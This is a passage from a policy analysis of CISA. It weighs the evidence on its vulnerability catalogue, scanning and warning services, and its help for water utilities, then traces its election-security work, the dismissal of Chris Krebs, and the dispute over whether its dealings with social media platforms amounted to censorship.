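CISA's own figures allow a closer comparison, because both groups they cover were dealing with CISA. SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA's KEV Catalog Initiative* reported that, by 2023, the number of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen 72 percent at federal agencies, which CISA can order to patch, and 31 percent at local governments and infrastructure operators. Orders seem to achieve more than CISA's attention alone, although the agencies may have started with a bigger backlog of easy repairs.

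It is harder to establish whether the list changes the behaviour of organisations outside the government. Edwards found that organisations took 174 days from detection to repair half of the listed flaws, and 621 days to repair half of the unlisted ones. But nearly 60 percent of the listed flaws were critical, compared with 30 percent of the rest, and people hurry to repair critical flaws anyway. Organisations repaired listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted critical ones, though there was almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. Severity therefore explains only part of the gap, but the list may not explain the rest, because flaws under attack also get press coverage and urgent messages from the software's maker.

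Newer data show a smaller gap. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median repair time of 87 days for flaws known to be under attack and 107 days for others. Moody's, the credit-rating company, used Bitsight's figures from February 2026 on flaws disclosed in the previous two years. The two studies covered different sets of flaws, so the figures cannot show whether the list has lost influence since 2024.

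Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organisations, found that they fully repaired 26 percent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median repair time rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Over the same period, the median number of listed flaws per organisation rose from 11 to 16. Multiplying that median by the share repaired gives about 4.2 repaired flaws per organisation in both years. This estimate is crude because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organisations repaired about as many listed flaws as before and fell behind because there were more of them. Verizon's report compared this to a treadmill that is speeding up, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* by Abbasi (2026), who works for Qualys, the company that supplied the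 repair records.

If that reading is right, these organisations lacked staff time, and more warnings would not have supplied it. CISA has started to address the problem for federal agencies. In a directive issued on 10 June, CISA (2026) gave them three days to repair the most dangerous flaws but let them postpone less serious ones. CyberScoop reported that at one large agency, 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. CISA "strongly encouraged" infrastructure operators to work the same way, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. A short-staffed power company might gain more from learning what it can safely postpone than from another alert.

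### Who signs up for free scanning

The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that the number of operators enrolled in CISA's free scanning service nearly doubled in the two years to August 2024, reaching 7,791, and that the average time they took to fix flaws fell from 60 days to 30. CISA presented this as progress, and at least some of it must have been real improvement.

The fall could partly reflect who joined. Suppose 4,000 operators were enrolled at the start and took 60 days on average, and the 3,791 newcomers were careful organisations that already took only 20. The overall average would reach 30 days if the original members had improved to about 40. A third of the apparent gain would then come from new members who had not changed at all. Newcomers could not account for the whole fall, though. If the original members had still taken 60 days, the newcomers would have had to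 repair flaws in less than no time to bring the average down to 30. (This assumes that CISA's average gives each operator equal weight. If it counts individual flaws, a few large newcomers could have had a greater effect.)

CISA's earlier analysis, *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, avoided this difficulty by following nearly 3,500 organisations that had all enrolled before April 2022, and it also found positive trends. But following a fixed group does not solve the deeper selection problem. An organisation that asks for a scan usually has somebody who worries about security and has time to read the results, and it may have hired a security contractor the same month. Such an organisation would probably have improved without CISA, so its progress is weak evidence of what scanning would do for a utility that has never replied to CISA's emails.

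CISA could cheaply get much better evidence of whether its scanning service changes what operators do. When more operators apply than it can enrol at once, it could choose by lottery who goes first, and a company such as Bitsight could measure from outside how many exposed flaws the enrolled and waiting operators have. After six months, any large difference between the two groups would be due to the service. This would measure the effect only on operators that apply, but it would help CISA decide whether to spend its money on scanning or on recruiting operators that don't apply.

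The evidence for CISA's voluntary performance goals, a list of basic precautions published in October 2022, has the same weakness because it comes from the same scans. CISA (2025) reported on adoption by the 7,791 enrolled organisations and named healthcare, water, communications and government facilities as the sectors most affected. Operators made progress on six goals, including fixing known flaws, encrypting traffic and keeping industrial equipment off the public internet. Scans can detect these measures from outside, but not whether a hospital keeps usable backups or has rehearsed its response to an attack, which may matter more when one happens. The scans also cannot separate the effect of the goals from that of the scanning reports the same operators were receiving.

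### Warnings about ransomware

CISA also warns organisations that have not asked for help. In early 2023 it began to look for internet-facing devices with flaws that ransomware gangs were using, and to warn the owners. It sent warnings about 1,754 devices that year and later found that owners had fixed, shielded or disconnected 852 of them, or 49 percent. Some of those owners would have acted anyway, but CISA cannot tell how many because, as with the subpoena notices, it had no comparison group of similar owners it had not warned. In Edwards's figures, organisations repaired listed flaws about 2.5 times as fast if ransomware gangs were using them. Owners evidently respond to the threat of ransomware, whether or not the warning comes from CISA.

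A second service warns organizations that intruders have already broken in. Ransomware gangs often spend hours or days inside a network before they encrypt anything. Security researchers who spot the intrusion tip off CISA, whose staff call the victim and try to get through before encryption starts. They made more than 2,000 of these calls in 2024.

Nobody has published a controlled estimate of how many attacks the calls prevented, but voluntary help has the best chance of working here. A school or factory with an intruder on its network doesn't know about the danger and will suffer much of the damage itself, so it has every reason to act once someone tells it. The usual objection to voluntary security, that operators spend too little because others bear the losses, therefore has less force. The call also has to come quickly and from someone the victim will believe, and a legal power to punish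 would do little to make it faster or more credible. The victim still needs someone to answer the phone and someone who can remove the intruder.

### Asking software makers to do better

Operators have less to repair if their suppliers sell them safer software. In May 2024, CISA launched the Secure by Design pledge, in which software makers promised to work towards seven goals within a year, such as wider use of multifactor authentication and fewer default passwords. Sixty-eight companies signed at first, and the number later passed 250. The pledge had no legal force, and signatories chose how to measure their progress and reported it themselves. The only easily comparable figure is therefore the number of signatories, which does not show whether their software became safer.

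CISA set a harder goal in 2023, when it said that additions to its catalogue of exploited flaws should eventually become rare. But KBY Technologies, in *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), counted 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November, against 224 in 2025. Among these, flaws in products from Cisco, one of the pledge's first signatories, rose from seven to 22.

The count does not show that the pledge failed. It depends on how hard attackers look for flaws as well as on how well companies write software, and many of the flaws were probably in code written before 2024. AI has also made flaws much easier to find. Poireault noted that Microsoft broke its record for security updates in three consecutive monthly releases in 2026. A fairer test would compare new products from signatories with similar products from non-signatories, but even that could mislead, because the companies most confident of their security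 might have been the most likely to sign.

There is somewhat better evidence that a public body can influence software makers without giving them orders. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) cites research showing that vendors release patches faster when an official computer emergency response team, or a similar authority, discloses the flaw. CISA makes such disclosures. When one leads to a faster patch, every customer who installs it benefits, including those who have never dealt with CISA.

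### The legal protection for sharing

Companies that tell CISA or each other about attacks take a legal risk. If a bank warns CISA and three rival banks that criminals are attacking it from particular internet addresses, a customer might sue it for passing on personal data, and the banks might be accused of collusion. The 2015 information-sharing law protects companies from such claims, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a threat in the way it prescribes. It also prevents journalists and rivals from using freedom-of-information requests to obtain what companies send to the government.

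Congress gave the cyber information-sharing law a ten-year life, and it expired at the end of September 2025. Since then Congress has revived it only for short periods, mostly by attaching it to temporary spending bills. By November 2026 it had lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest extension moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

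A long extension has support from both parties and from the Trump administration's senior cyber officials. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that 35 business groups asked Congress on 1 November to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill. Only the House version contained one. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, who also blocked the extension of the chemical programme and now chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law. He wants any long renewal to restrict government contacts with social media companies. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency that has the same initials.

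Sharing does not seem to have collapsed during the lapses in the legal protection. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share or from building up their sharing. His members already had agreements, lawyers and habits of sharing, so they were the companies least likely to stop. A regional hospital group deciding whether to share for the first time has no such agreements or habits, and its lawyers may reasonably advise it to wait until the law is settled. The damage from a short lapse would therefore be mostly sharing that never began, which nobody can count.

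Companies also lost the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which since 2006 had let officials and industry representatives discuss threats and weaknesses in private. The council was exempt from a federal law on advisory committees that generally requires the government to announce such meetings and open them to the public. A pipeline company will not describe its weak points in a public meeting. DHS ended the council in March 2025 and later planned a replacement called ANCHOR, but CISA was still setting it up eighteen months after the closure (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Companies could still talk to CISA one at a time, but that made it harder to agree on a plan for a whole industry.

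Both protections depended on decisions the government could reverse or let expire, a weakness of the voluntary model that its defenders seldom mention. They argue that companies will talk to the government if they trust it, but a company's lawyers also have to be confident that today's rules will still apply next year.

### The July 2026 attacks on water utilities

In July 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities by interfering with internet-connected controllers, GAO reported in September. Intruders hit dozens of systems in Minnesota, apparently in the same wave, and within days CISA urged utilities to secure any controllers reachable from the public internet, according to SecurityWeek.

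For more than three years, CISA had advised operators through its performance goals to keep industrial equipment off the public internet, and its free scans look for exposed equipment. The utilities that the attackers reached had either not received the advice or not acted on it.

Coverage is a large part of the problem. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. The 7,791 organisations enrolled in scanning in August 2024 came from many sectors, and even if all of them had been water systems, the service would have covered fewer than one in six. Money is another part of the problem. If a security specialist costs $100,000 a year, hiring one would cost a city utility with 300,000 customers 33 cents per customer, and a village utility with 1,000 customers $100 per customer. The village may have one operator who also reads the meters, and he may have put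 the controller online to check a pump at night without driving to it.

CISA's best-known product, its catalogue of security flaws, is less useful to a utility operator than to an office manager. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, a 2025 study of all 1,364 flaws listed that July, examined whether the catalogue's advice was good enough for industrial equipment, where prompt updating is rarely feasible. A utility cannot easily stop a treatment plant to install software, so it often needs a workaround and someone who knows the equipment well enough to apply it safely.

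CISA has few people who can help with such equipment. In a March 2024 audit, GAO heard good accounts of this help from 12 of the 13 non-federal organisations it consulted, mostly from people who had already worked with CISA. Seven also described bad experiences, such as long delays in publishing flaws. CISA officials told the auditors that the team that hunted for intruders in industrial systems and responded to attacks had four federal employees and five contractors, too few to deal with major attacks in several places at once. An attack on dozens of utilities in one state would severely test a team of that size. GAO noted in its *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), published the same month as the water attacks, that CISA had still not told the sector risk management agencies how to work with others on these risks.

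Defenders of voluntary help can fairly reply that an order would not have given the village any money either. They can also argue that voluntary help is faster. In April 2024, CISA added a flaw in Cisco equipment to its catalogue on the same day that Cisco's researchers described how spies were using it. Companies still had no duty to report incidents more than four years after Congress passed CIRCIA. Attackers change their methods in weeks, so a regulator that had to write a rule for each method would always be late. A utility that trusts its regional CISA adviser can call for help the same afternoon.

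Yet the Cisco case shows that a quick warning may achieve little. The security company Tenable reported that energy companies and utilities were among the slowest to repair the flaw. Government bodies were among the fastest but still took 116 days on average, although the deadline for federal agencies was seven days. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found faster repairs in regulated sectors such as healthcare and telecommunications, but only presumed that regulation was the cause. *To Patch or Not to Patch* found little data on what official mandates achieve.

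On this evidence, voluntary help works best for operators that have competent staff but lack a particular piece of information. Small waterworks usually lack the staff. A legal duty might lead their owners to disconnect an exposed controller, which costs little, but anything more demanding would require money or a specialist shared with other towns.

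## How did CISA become involved in elections, and why was its first director fired?

Like small water utilities, most of the roughly 10,300 election offices in the US are local, and the federal government can't tell them how to secure their computers. CISA's predecessor began helping them after Russian hackers probed state election systems in 2016. State officials resented the offer at first, but many came to value the help. This work led CISA to rebut false claims about the 2020 election, including some that President Trump was making, and he fired its director.

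### Russian hackers and the states in 2016

In mid-July 2016, officials in Illinois noticed an unusual amount of data leaving the state's voter registration website. Intruders had broken into the database behind it and were copying records. On 18 August the FBI sent technical staff in every state a list of internet addresses linked to the attack, and other states began to find the same addresses in their logs. By late September, DHS had concluded that the Russian government had potentially targeted election-related networks in 21 states. Intelligence that emerged in 2018 suggested that it had targeted all 50 states.

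Most of this activity was reconnaissance. A DHS official, Samuel Liles, compared it to walking down a street to see who is home, although in a few cases the hackers "made it through the door". The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) found no evidence that anyone had changed votes or manipulated voting machines. The committee acknowledged that its insight was limited, partly because it didn't know how thoroughly states had examined their registration databases.

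The committee could not establish what Russia wanted. The hackers may have been looking for weaknesses to use later, or Russia may have expected Americans to discover the intrusions and lose confidence in the result. The second possibility meant that a public warning could do the damage officials were trying to prevent, and it gave a network-security agency a reason to care about what voters believed.

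DHS was badly prepared to help. Michael Daniel, then President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told the committee that the department had only "four or five" teams to lend to states. The FBI's August alert did not mention Russia, so state technicians treated the addresses in it like the thousands of others that constantly scanned their systems, and very few told election officials.

### The 2017 designation

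Jeh Johnson, Obama's secretary of homeland security, thought election systems should count as critical infrastructure. He suggested this to reporters on 3 August 2016 and to state election officials on a conference call twelve days later. On the call, he said he knew of no specific or credible threat to election systems. By then, as the Senate Intelligence Committee pointed out, more than a month had passed since the Illinois breach and two months since a breach in another state.

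Several officials told Johnson that elections were the states' responsibility and that they did not want a federal takeover. He later called this a "profound misunderstanding", in testimony that Hendry (2017) published in *Read Jeh Johnson's prepared testimony on Russia*. He set the idea aside until after the election and concentrated on getting states to accept help. By election day, 33 states and 36 cities and counties had used DHS's scanning tools or asked for its advice on fixing weaknesses.

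Johnson made the designation on 6 January 2017, two weeks before he left office. It covered polling places, storage sites, vote-counting centres, registration databases and voting machines, which became a new subsector of the government facilities sector. It gave DHS no power to regulate elections. The *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure* (2017) said that it would let DHS prioritise cybersecurity help for election officials, "but only for those who request it".

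Many state officials were not reassured. The National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS, 2017) called the designation "legally and historically unprecedented", and its members voted the next month to oppose it. Christy McCormick, a member of the Election Assistance Commission, the federal body that helps states with voting equipment, attacked the designation's "vast" scope and Friday-night announcement in *Statement by Commissioner Christy McCormick* (2017). Some Democrats had doubts too. Alex Padilla, who ran California's elections, said the designation raised "important questions" (California Secretary of State, *Secretary Padilla Responds to DHS Designation of Election Systems as Critical Infrastructure*, 2017). Trump's first homeland security secretary, John Kelly, nevertheless kept the designation.

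The states also complained, more practically, that DHS had notified whoever ran the networks Russia targeted, often without telling the election office. Many election officials first learned from the press, or from a Senate hearing in June 2017, that Russia had targeted 21 states. Officials who had heard nothing assumed their states had not been targeted, and some said so in press releases. When DHS held a conference call in September to clear up the confusion, officials in one state thought the call "just showed how little DHS knew about elections".

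### How CISA won the states over

DHS improved the relationship partly by giving state and local officials most of the votes on a council it helped set up in October 2017 to coordinate election security. They held 24 of the 27 voting places, and DHS held one. DHS also drew up a contact list that included election officials as well as technicians. One state asked DHS to watch its network during a 2017 election but kept control by writing into the agreement that the department's access would end a week after the vote.

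In February 2018 DHS and its partners created a shared information centre for election offices, which the non-profit Center for Internet Security ran with federal money. Membership was free, and the centre sent out alerts and explained technical terms in language a county clerk could use. It also placed sensors on networks supporting voter registration to compare traffic with known signs of attack and raise an alarm if they found a match. On election day, officials around the country reported problems in an online chat room open to members, so if one state's registration site failed, officials elsewhere could learn the cause before the same thing happened to them.

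Congress created CISA that November, and the agency took over the work. It also ran national exercises in which officials spent three days working through an imagined attack, deciding whom they would call and what they would tell voters. The June 2019 exercise involved 47 states and the District of Columbia. CISA's regional advisers inspected storage sites for voting machines and helped election offices choose among its free technical services.

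| Service, 2018 to November 2019 | What it involved | Provided to states | Provided to local offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous scanning | Checking internet-facing systems for known flaws | 40 | 161 |
| Risk and vulnerability assessment | A detailed test of a network's defences | 26 | 20 |
| Remote penetration test | Trying to break in from outside | 4 | 44 |
| Phishing assessment | Sending staff fake malicious emails to see who clicks | 10 | 5 |
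| Customised poster | Explaining local risks and safeguards | 19 | 1,202 |

CISA reached states much more successfully than local offices, according to these figures from GAO's *Election Security* (2020). It provided local offices with 230 technical services and more than five times as many posters. Even if each of the 161 local scans went to a different office, they covered less than 2 percent of the 10,300 local offices. But the information centre had 2,267 local members, or about 22 percent. Some of the other offices probably had protection from their state's technology department or a contractor.

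State officials who used the services generally liked them. In seven of the eight states where GAO interviewed officials, they said they were very satisfied with CISA's election work, and in five they said relations had improved markedly since early 2017. GAO cautioned that its small sample could not represent every state. The change is still striking, because the secretaries of state had voted against the designation only three years earlier. It may have helped that CISA had not gained any power over them in the meantime.

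The work had weaknesses. In late 2017, two states that had asked for on-site tests expected to wait until after their August 2018 primaries. In November 2019, CISA had only 24 cybersecurity advisers to serve all 16 infrastructure sectors. It also missed its January 2020 target for finishing its plans for that year's election. Its officials told GAO that they were unlikely to write detailed operations plans for two parts of the work. One of these, making the public aware of foreign influence, would bring CISA into conflict with the president. GAO urged CISA to plan for that part too, and DHS agreed.

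### Rumor Control

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the election, Krebs announced a web page called Rumor Control. In a statement from CISA (2020), he said he was confident that no foreign hacker could change anyone's vote. He expected foreign governments to exaggerate what they had done, and warned that the days around the election would be the perfect time for it. A crashed website might be enough to start a rumor that the election had been stolen. Voters would be harder to frighten if they already knew that a crash could not affect the count.

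Each entry began with a true statement, labelled "Reality", followed by the "Rumor" and a longer explanation under "Get the Facts". Security Today's *Election Security* (2020) reproduced 18 entries as they stood on 6 November. One addressed a rumour that poll workers had given certain voters Sharpie felt-tip pens so that machines would reject their ballots. CISA explained that election offices provide approved pens to everyone who marks a paper ballot by hand. Ink might bleed through the paper, but many offices offset the columns on the two sides so that a stain would not land on another choice. If a scanner could not read the ballot, officials could count it by hand or copy it onto a clean one.

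CISA did not say who had started the rumour. Most of its entries dealt with things a foreign hacker might exploit, such as a defaced results page or a forged email. But the corrections applied equally to Americans who made the same claims. In one entry, CISA told voters that results could change for days after the election as officials counted the remaining ballots, and that this was not a sign of hacking. In another, it explained why it would be very hard to swing an election with home-printed postal ballots.

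Trump had insisted for months that postal voting invited fraud. Before election day, KERO's *Rumor control* described CISA's work as a quiet "counternarrative" to the president's claims. CISA's page contradicted his speeches, but the agency avoided criticising him directly. The Associated Press' *2020 Latest* (2020) noted that when CISA denied a rumour that DHS had a role in printing and auditing ballots, it did not comment on his complaint that the count was corrupt.

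### The statement of 12 November

Nine days after the vote, with Trump refusing to concede to Joe Biden, ten members of the government and industry councils for election security issued a joint statement. NASS's *Joint Statement from Elections Infrastructure Government Coordinating Council* (2020) lists only two federal officials among the signatories: Bob Kolasky, an assistant director of CISA, and Benjamin Hovland, who chaired the Election Assistance Commission. Krebs did not sign. Of the other eight, three represented state and local election officials and five came from the industry council, including three from companies that make voting equipment.

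The signatories wrote that there was "no evidence" that any voting system had lost or changed votes or been compromised in any other way. They pointed out that every state with a close result had a paper record of each vote. They also cited pre-election testing of voting equipment and the equipment's certification by states and the federal commission.

The paper records mattered most, because they let officials check a machine's count without trusting the machine. Suppose a county's voters cast 5,100 paper ballots for one candidate and 4,900 for the other, and a hacked scanner moves 200 of the winner's votes to the loser. The scanner would report the wrong winner, but a hand count of the ballots would expose the error. An audit checks the count by comparing a sample of ballots with the machine's results. In November 2016, five states had used only paperless voting machines and another nine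 had used some. A recount on those machines would have relied on the same software and electronic records as the original count.

Officials were still checking the results when the ten signed the statement, so "no evidence" could only mean none so far. Later checks supported the statement. Georgia, one of the closest states, counted about five million ballots by hand and announced on 19 November that Biden had won. The equipment makers had an interest in vouching for their own products, but anyone who doubted them could look to the hand count.

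The statement's best-known sentence, which called the election "the most secure in American history," had less evidence behind it. The signatories didn't say how they had measured security. Wider use of paper records, sensors and testing made it reasonable to think 2020 was more secure than 2016, but nobody had the evidence to rank it against every earlier election. Most readers probably also took the phrase to cover voter fraud as well as the security of equipment.

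### The dismissal of Krebs

Krebs already expected to lose his job. The day after the joint statement, Fortune's *The 2020 election was the most secure in American history* (2020) reported that officials who protected elections were leaving the administration or expecting Trump to fire them. On 17 November, Krebs wrote on Twitter that 59 election security experts agreed that, in every case they knew of, the claims of fraud "either have been unsubstantiated or are technically incoherent" (VOA, 2020).

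Trump dismissed Krebs on Twitter that evening, calling his recent statement on the election's security "highly inaccurate". According to WHYY's *CISA Director Chris Krebs fired after trying to correct voter fraud disinformation* (2020), Trump alleged that dead people had voted, that officials had kept observers out of polling places, that people had voted late and that "glitches" in voting machines had switched votes to Biden.

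Only the allegation about glitches directly contradicted the ten signatories' statement about voting systems. A paper trail can show that a machine counted correctly, but not whether someone cast a dead relative's ballot, which officials have to check by comparing voter records with death records. Trump offered no evidence for his allegations, and *Trump fires top U.S. election cybersecurity official who defended vote* (Menn and Bing, 2020) reported that election officials in both parties had seen no serious irregularities.

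The statement's political effect did not depend on its accuracy. Trump was asking courts and state officials to reject the results while an agency in his own administration, led by a director he had appointed, was telling the public that the equipment had worked. His opponents could quote CISA against him. To supporters who believed the election was stolen, CISA seemed to have taken the other side, and more technical detail was unlikely to change their minds.

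On balance, CISA was right to say that it knew of no compromised voting systems, though it could have left out the superlative. It had relevant expertise, and it had spent three years persuading state officials that it would help in a crisis. Those officials were now accused of rigging the count, and silence would have damaged their trust in CISA and left voters with less information. CISA did take a risk by not leaving the matter to the officials, who had run the election and did not work for the president. It needs the cooperation of operators whichever party is in power, and it loses some of that cooperation if half the country considers it partisan. More modest wording would probably not have saved Krebs, because the president objected to the substance.

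Krebs had no legal protection, and Brandon Wales, a senior CISA official, replaced him as acting director. Later that month Joseph diGenova, a lawyer for Trump's campaign, said Krebs should be shot. Krebs sued him and the campaign, saying he had received a barrage of threats, and diGenova apologised the following April. CISA kept the web page for later elections under the name *Election Security Rumor vs. Reality*, and referred readers with questions about their own state to the associations of state election officials. It began to withdraw from election work in 2025, after Trump returned to office.

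### The 2025 memorandum

On 9 April 2025, Trump signed a memorandum, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, ordering agencies to revoke any security clearance Krebs held. He also ordered them to suspend the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs until officials had reviewed them. The memorandum named SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs was then an executive, so its employees could lose access to classified information because of something a colleague had done in government more than four years earlier.

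Trump ordered the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security to review Krebs's conduct in government, including whether he had leaked classified information. He also wanted a "comprehensive evaluation" of everything CISA had done in the previous six years. Krebs led CISA for only about the first 19 months of that period, so most of the work under review happened under his successors.

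Trump accused Krebs of using CISA to censor conservative opinions about the election and COVID-19, and of hiding the controversy over the laptop of Biden's son Hunter from the public. These charges mostly concern CISA's dealings with social media companies, which Congress and the courts had already examined. Trump also accused Krebs of having "falsely and baselessly denied that the 2020 election was rigged and stolen". This repeated the complaint from November 2020, and the memorandum gave no evidence for it.

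Another charge against Krebs, that he had dismissed serious weaknesses in voting machines, has some merit. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2017 that his team had found ways to steal votes on every system it studied. Yet Rumor Control listed as a rumour the idea that "a bad actor could change election results without detection". That was a real danger in places without paper records. CISA replied that most voters would use paper and that officials could audit the count, which was a good answer for the states that decided the 2020 election. Halderman had shown that an attack was possible, but not that one had happened.

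Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan of the New York Times later reported that Trump told his staff to "take a look at" Krebs after someone reminded him that Krebs had denied there was fraud in 2020. If so, Trump's grievance about the election prompted the review, and the broader case about censorship came afterwards.

Krebs resigned from SentinelOne later in April, saying the decision was his own. At the end of the month he said the government had removed him from Global Entry, which speeds approved travellers through border checks, and that he suspected retribution. He had already answered the substance of the accusation in a December 2020 Washington Post article, where he repeated that the election was not rigged.

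The government had apparently published no findings from either review by early December 2026. Trump had set no deadline for the report and had asked to receive it through the White House counsel, so the two departments could have finished the report without telling the public.

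## Did CISA censor speech?

Trump's charge that CISA censored conservatives rests mostly on its dealings with social media companies. During the 2018 and 2020 elections, CISA forwarded complaints from election officials about posts they believed were false, and the companies labelled or removed some of them. CISA had no power to make them do so, and no message has come to light in which it threatened a company that refused. Its critics say a request from a federal security agency is intimidating even without a threat. Lower courts disagreed about this, and in 2024 the Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on whether anyone's rights had been violated.

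### From a county clerk to a platform

Suppose that in October 2020 a county clerk saw a Facebook post telling people they could vote by text message, and she didn't know anyone at Facebook. She sent a link and a screenshot to the Center for Internet Security's information centre for election offices. The centre passed the complaint to CISA, whose staff forwarded it to Facebook. Facebook checked the post against its own rules and decided whether to leave it up, label it or take it down. CISA then told the clerk what it had heard from Facebook.

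CISA called this switchboarding because its staff connected the two sides like telephone operators. Brian Scully, who led the team responsible, testified in January 2023 that CISA had done this for the 2018 and 2020 elections. He agreed that a report from CISA could lead a company to apply its content rules to a post. In 2020, CISA's emails included a notice that CISA had not written the complaint and would not treat a company better or worse for its decision.

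### The outside researchers

Many of the same complaints reached the Election Integrity Partnership, a temporary coalition of research groups at Stanford University, the University of Washington, the Atlantic Council think tank and Graphika, a company that analyses social media. The partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021) traces the idea for the coalition to four Stanford students who had worked as volunteer interns at CISA. No federal agency was responsible for monitoring and correcting false claims about elections, and the First Amendment would probably prevent law enforcement from intervening if the claims came from Americans. The organisers presented their plan to CISA on 9 July 2020 and launched the partnership later that month.

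According to the partnership, the students took the idea to Stanford, which consulted CISA. But House investigators later published a July 2020 email in which Graham Brookie, who ran the Atlantic Council's team, wrote that the group had been set up "at the request of DHS/CISA". The partnership's acknowledgements list private foundations and some federal research grants, but no money from CISA.

The partnership opened a "ticket" for each suspicious post or story. A junior analyst archived the material and looked for a published fact-check, and a senior analyst traced where it came from and how far it had spread. A manager then decided whether to alert anyone outside the partnership. Analysts alerted a social media company only if the post seemed to break that company's published rules. Complaints that election officials sent to the information centre entered the same system, and the centre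 received the analysts' findings.

| The partnership's count, September to November 2020 | Result |
|---|---|
| Tickets within its scope | 639 |
| Tickets from the Center for Internet Security | 16% |
| Tickets shared with an outside organisation | 363 |
| Tickets about claims that undermined trust in the results | 72% |
| Tickets about false voting instructions or procedures | 21% |
| Tickets with a sign of foreign interference | Under 1% |
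| Tickets for which analysts found a fact-check | 42% |
| Response rate of Twitter, Google, Facebook and TikTok | 75% or more each |
| Reported links that platforms labelled, removed or put behind a warning | 35% |

The response rate includes every ticket that a platform confirmed it was looking into, whatever the platform then decided. The platforms took no action on 65 percent of the links reported to them, labelled 21 percent and removed 13 percent.

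InfluenceWatch, a conservative reference site, says the partnership flagged 4,800 links. If the platforms acted on 35 percent of them, they labelled, hid or removed about 1,700. Most of the 639 tickets came from the partnership's own analysts. The Center for Internet Security, the main route for election officials' complaints, filed about 100.

One of those complaints concerned a tweet by President Trump. RealClearInvestigations' *How the Federal-Private Speech Police Operated in 2020* (2023) used records of nearly 400 tickets that Stanford had produced for a House committee. It found that the information centre had opened a ticket about the tweet on 27 October 2020, a week before the election. The centre, which depended on money from Trump's own administration, had thus reported one of his statements to people who could pass it to Twitter. His supporters understandably found this alarming.

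### The misinformation team and its advisers

Scully's team began in 2018 as the Countering Foreign Influence Task Force. In January 2021, CISA turned it into a team for "misinformation, disinformation and malinformation", which no longer had to concentrate on foreign sources. Misinformation is false information, and disinformation is false information that someone spreads deliberately. CISA defined malinformation as material "based on fact, but used out of context to mislead, harm, or manipulate". The House Judiciary Committee (2023) pointed this out in a letter to Alejandro Mayorkas, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, who had told the committee that malinformation was false.

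The DHS inspector general reported in 2022 that the team had only 15 full-time and part-time staff. Even if all of them had worked full time at $200,000 each, they would have cost $3 million a year, or roughly 0.1 percent of CISA's budget of about $2.6 billion. Much of their work was public education, including a leaflet that used an argument about pineapple on pizza to show how foreign trolls inflame disputes among Americans.

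CISA's leaders wanted to do more about false information. In November 2021, Easterly said that the most critical infrastructure was "our cognitive infrastructure", by which she meant people's ability to resist false information. The next month, CISA's outside advisory committee formed a subcommittee on misinformation. Its members included Kate Starbird, a University of Washington professor who had helped lead the Election Integrity Partnership; Vijaya Gadde, then Twitter's chief legal officer; and Spaulding, who had run CISA's predecessor. In June 2022, the subcommittee advised CISA to consider the whole information system, including cable news and talk radio. It could only make recommendations, but it was unwise to suggest that a security agency concern itself with talk radio.

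People often confuse this work with the Disinformation Governance Board, which DHS announced in April 2022. The board belonged to the department, not to CISA. DHS said the board would coordinate the department's existing work on disinformation and have no operational powers, but many people thought its name sounded like a ministry of truth. DHS paused the board after three weeks and abolished it in August.

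CISA stopped switchboarding in mid-2022. The advisory subcommittee disbanded after finishing its recommendations that year. The researchers revived their partnership on a smaller scale for the 2022 elections, and Stanford largely wound down its part in 2024. CISA's remaining work on false information ended in early 2025, when the new administration put the staff on leave.

### The case that it was censorship

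In June 2023, Republican staff on the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published *The Weaponization of CISA*, which called CISA the "nerve center" of federal surveillance and censorship on social media. That description is hard to reconcile with a team of 15 people, but the report's underlying argument is stronger than the description.

A company that receives a request from a federal security agency has to consider more than the agency's legal powers. Before the 2020 election, CISA helped organise regular meetings between the largest platforms and several government bodies, including the FBI, which can open investigations. Both presidential candidates were also attacking the law that protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. A manager at Twitter could reasonably decide that one user's post was not worth an argument with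 the government. The user would never learn that an official had been involved, and so could not challenge the decision.

The subject matter also troubled critics. CISA had justified its work as a defence against foreign interference, but fewer than 1 percent of the partnership's tickets had a foreign element. Almost half involved an exaggerated account of an issue, and another 17 percent involved claims that nobody could verify, such as a story about a friend of a friend. Americans exaggerate and repeat rumours about politics all the time, and the First Amendment generally protects their right to do so. Malinformation is an even harder category for a government agency to defend, because it can include true statements.

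The House staff also accused CISA of outsourcing. An agency that the Constitution forbids to suppress a post should not be able to get the same result by passing the post to a university or a charity. According to the House Judiciary Committee's letter, Kim Wyman, CISA's senior election adviser, admitted in July 2022 that CISA had moved the switchboarding to an organisation it funded, in order to evade the lawsuit that Missouri and Louisiana had brought that May. The committee based this claim on minutes of the advisory subcommittee.

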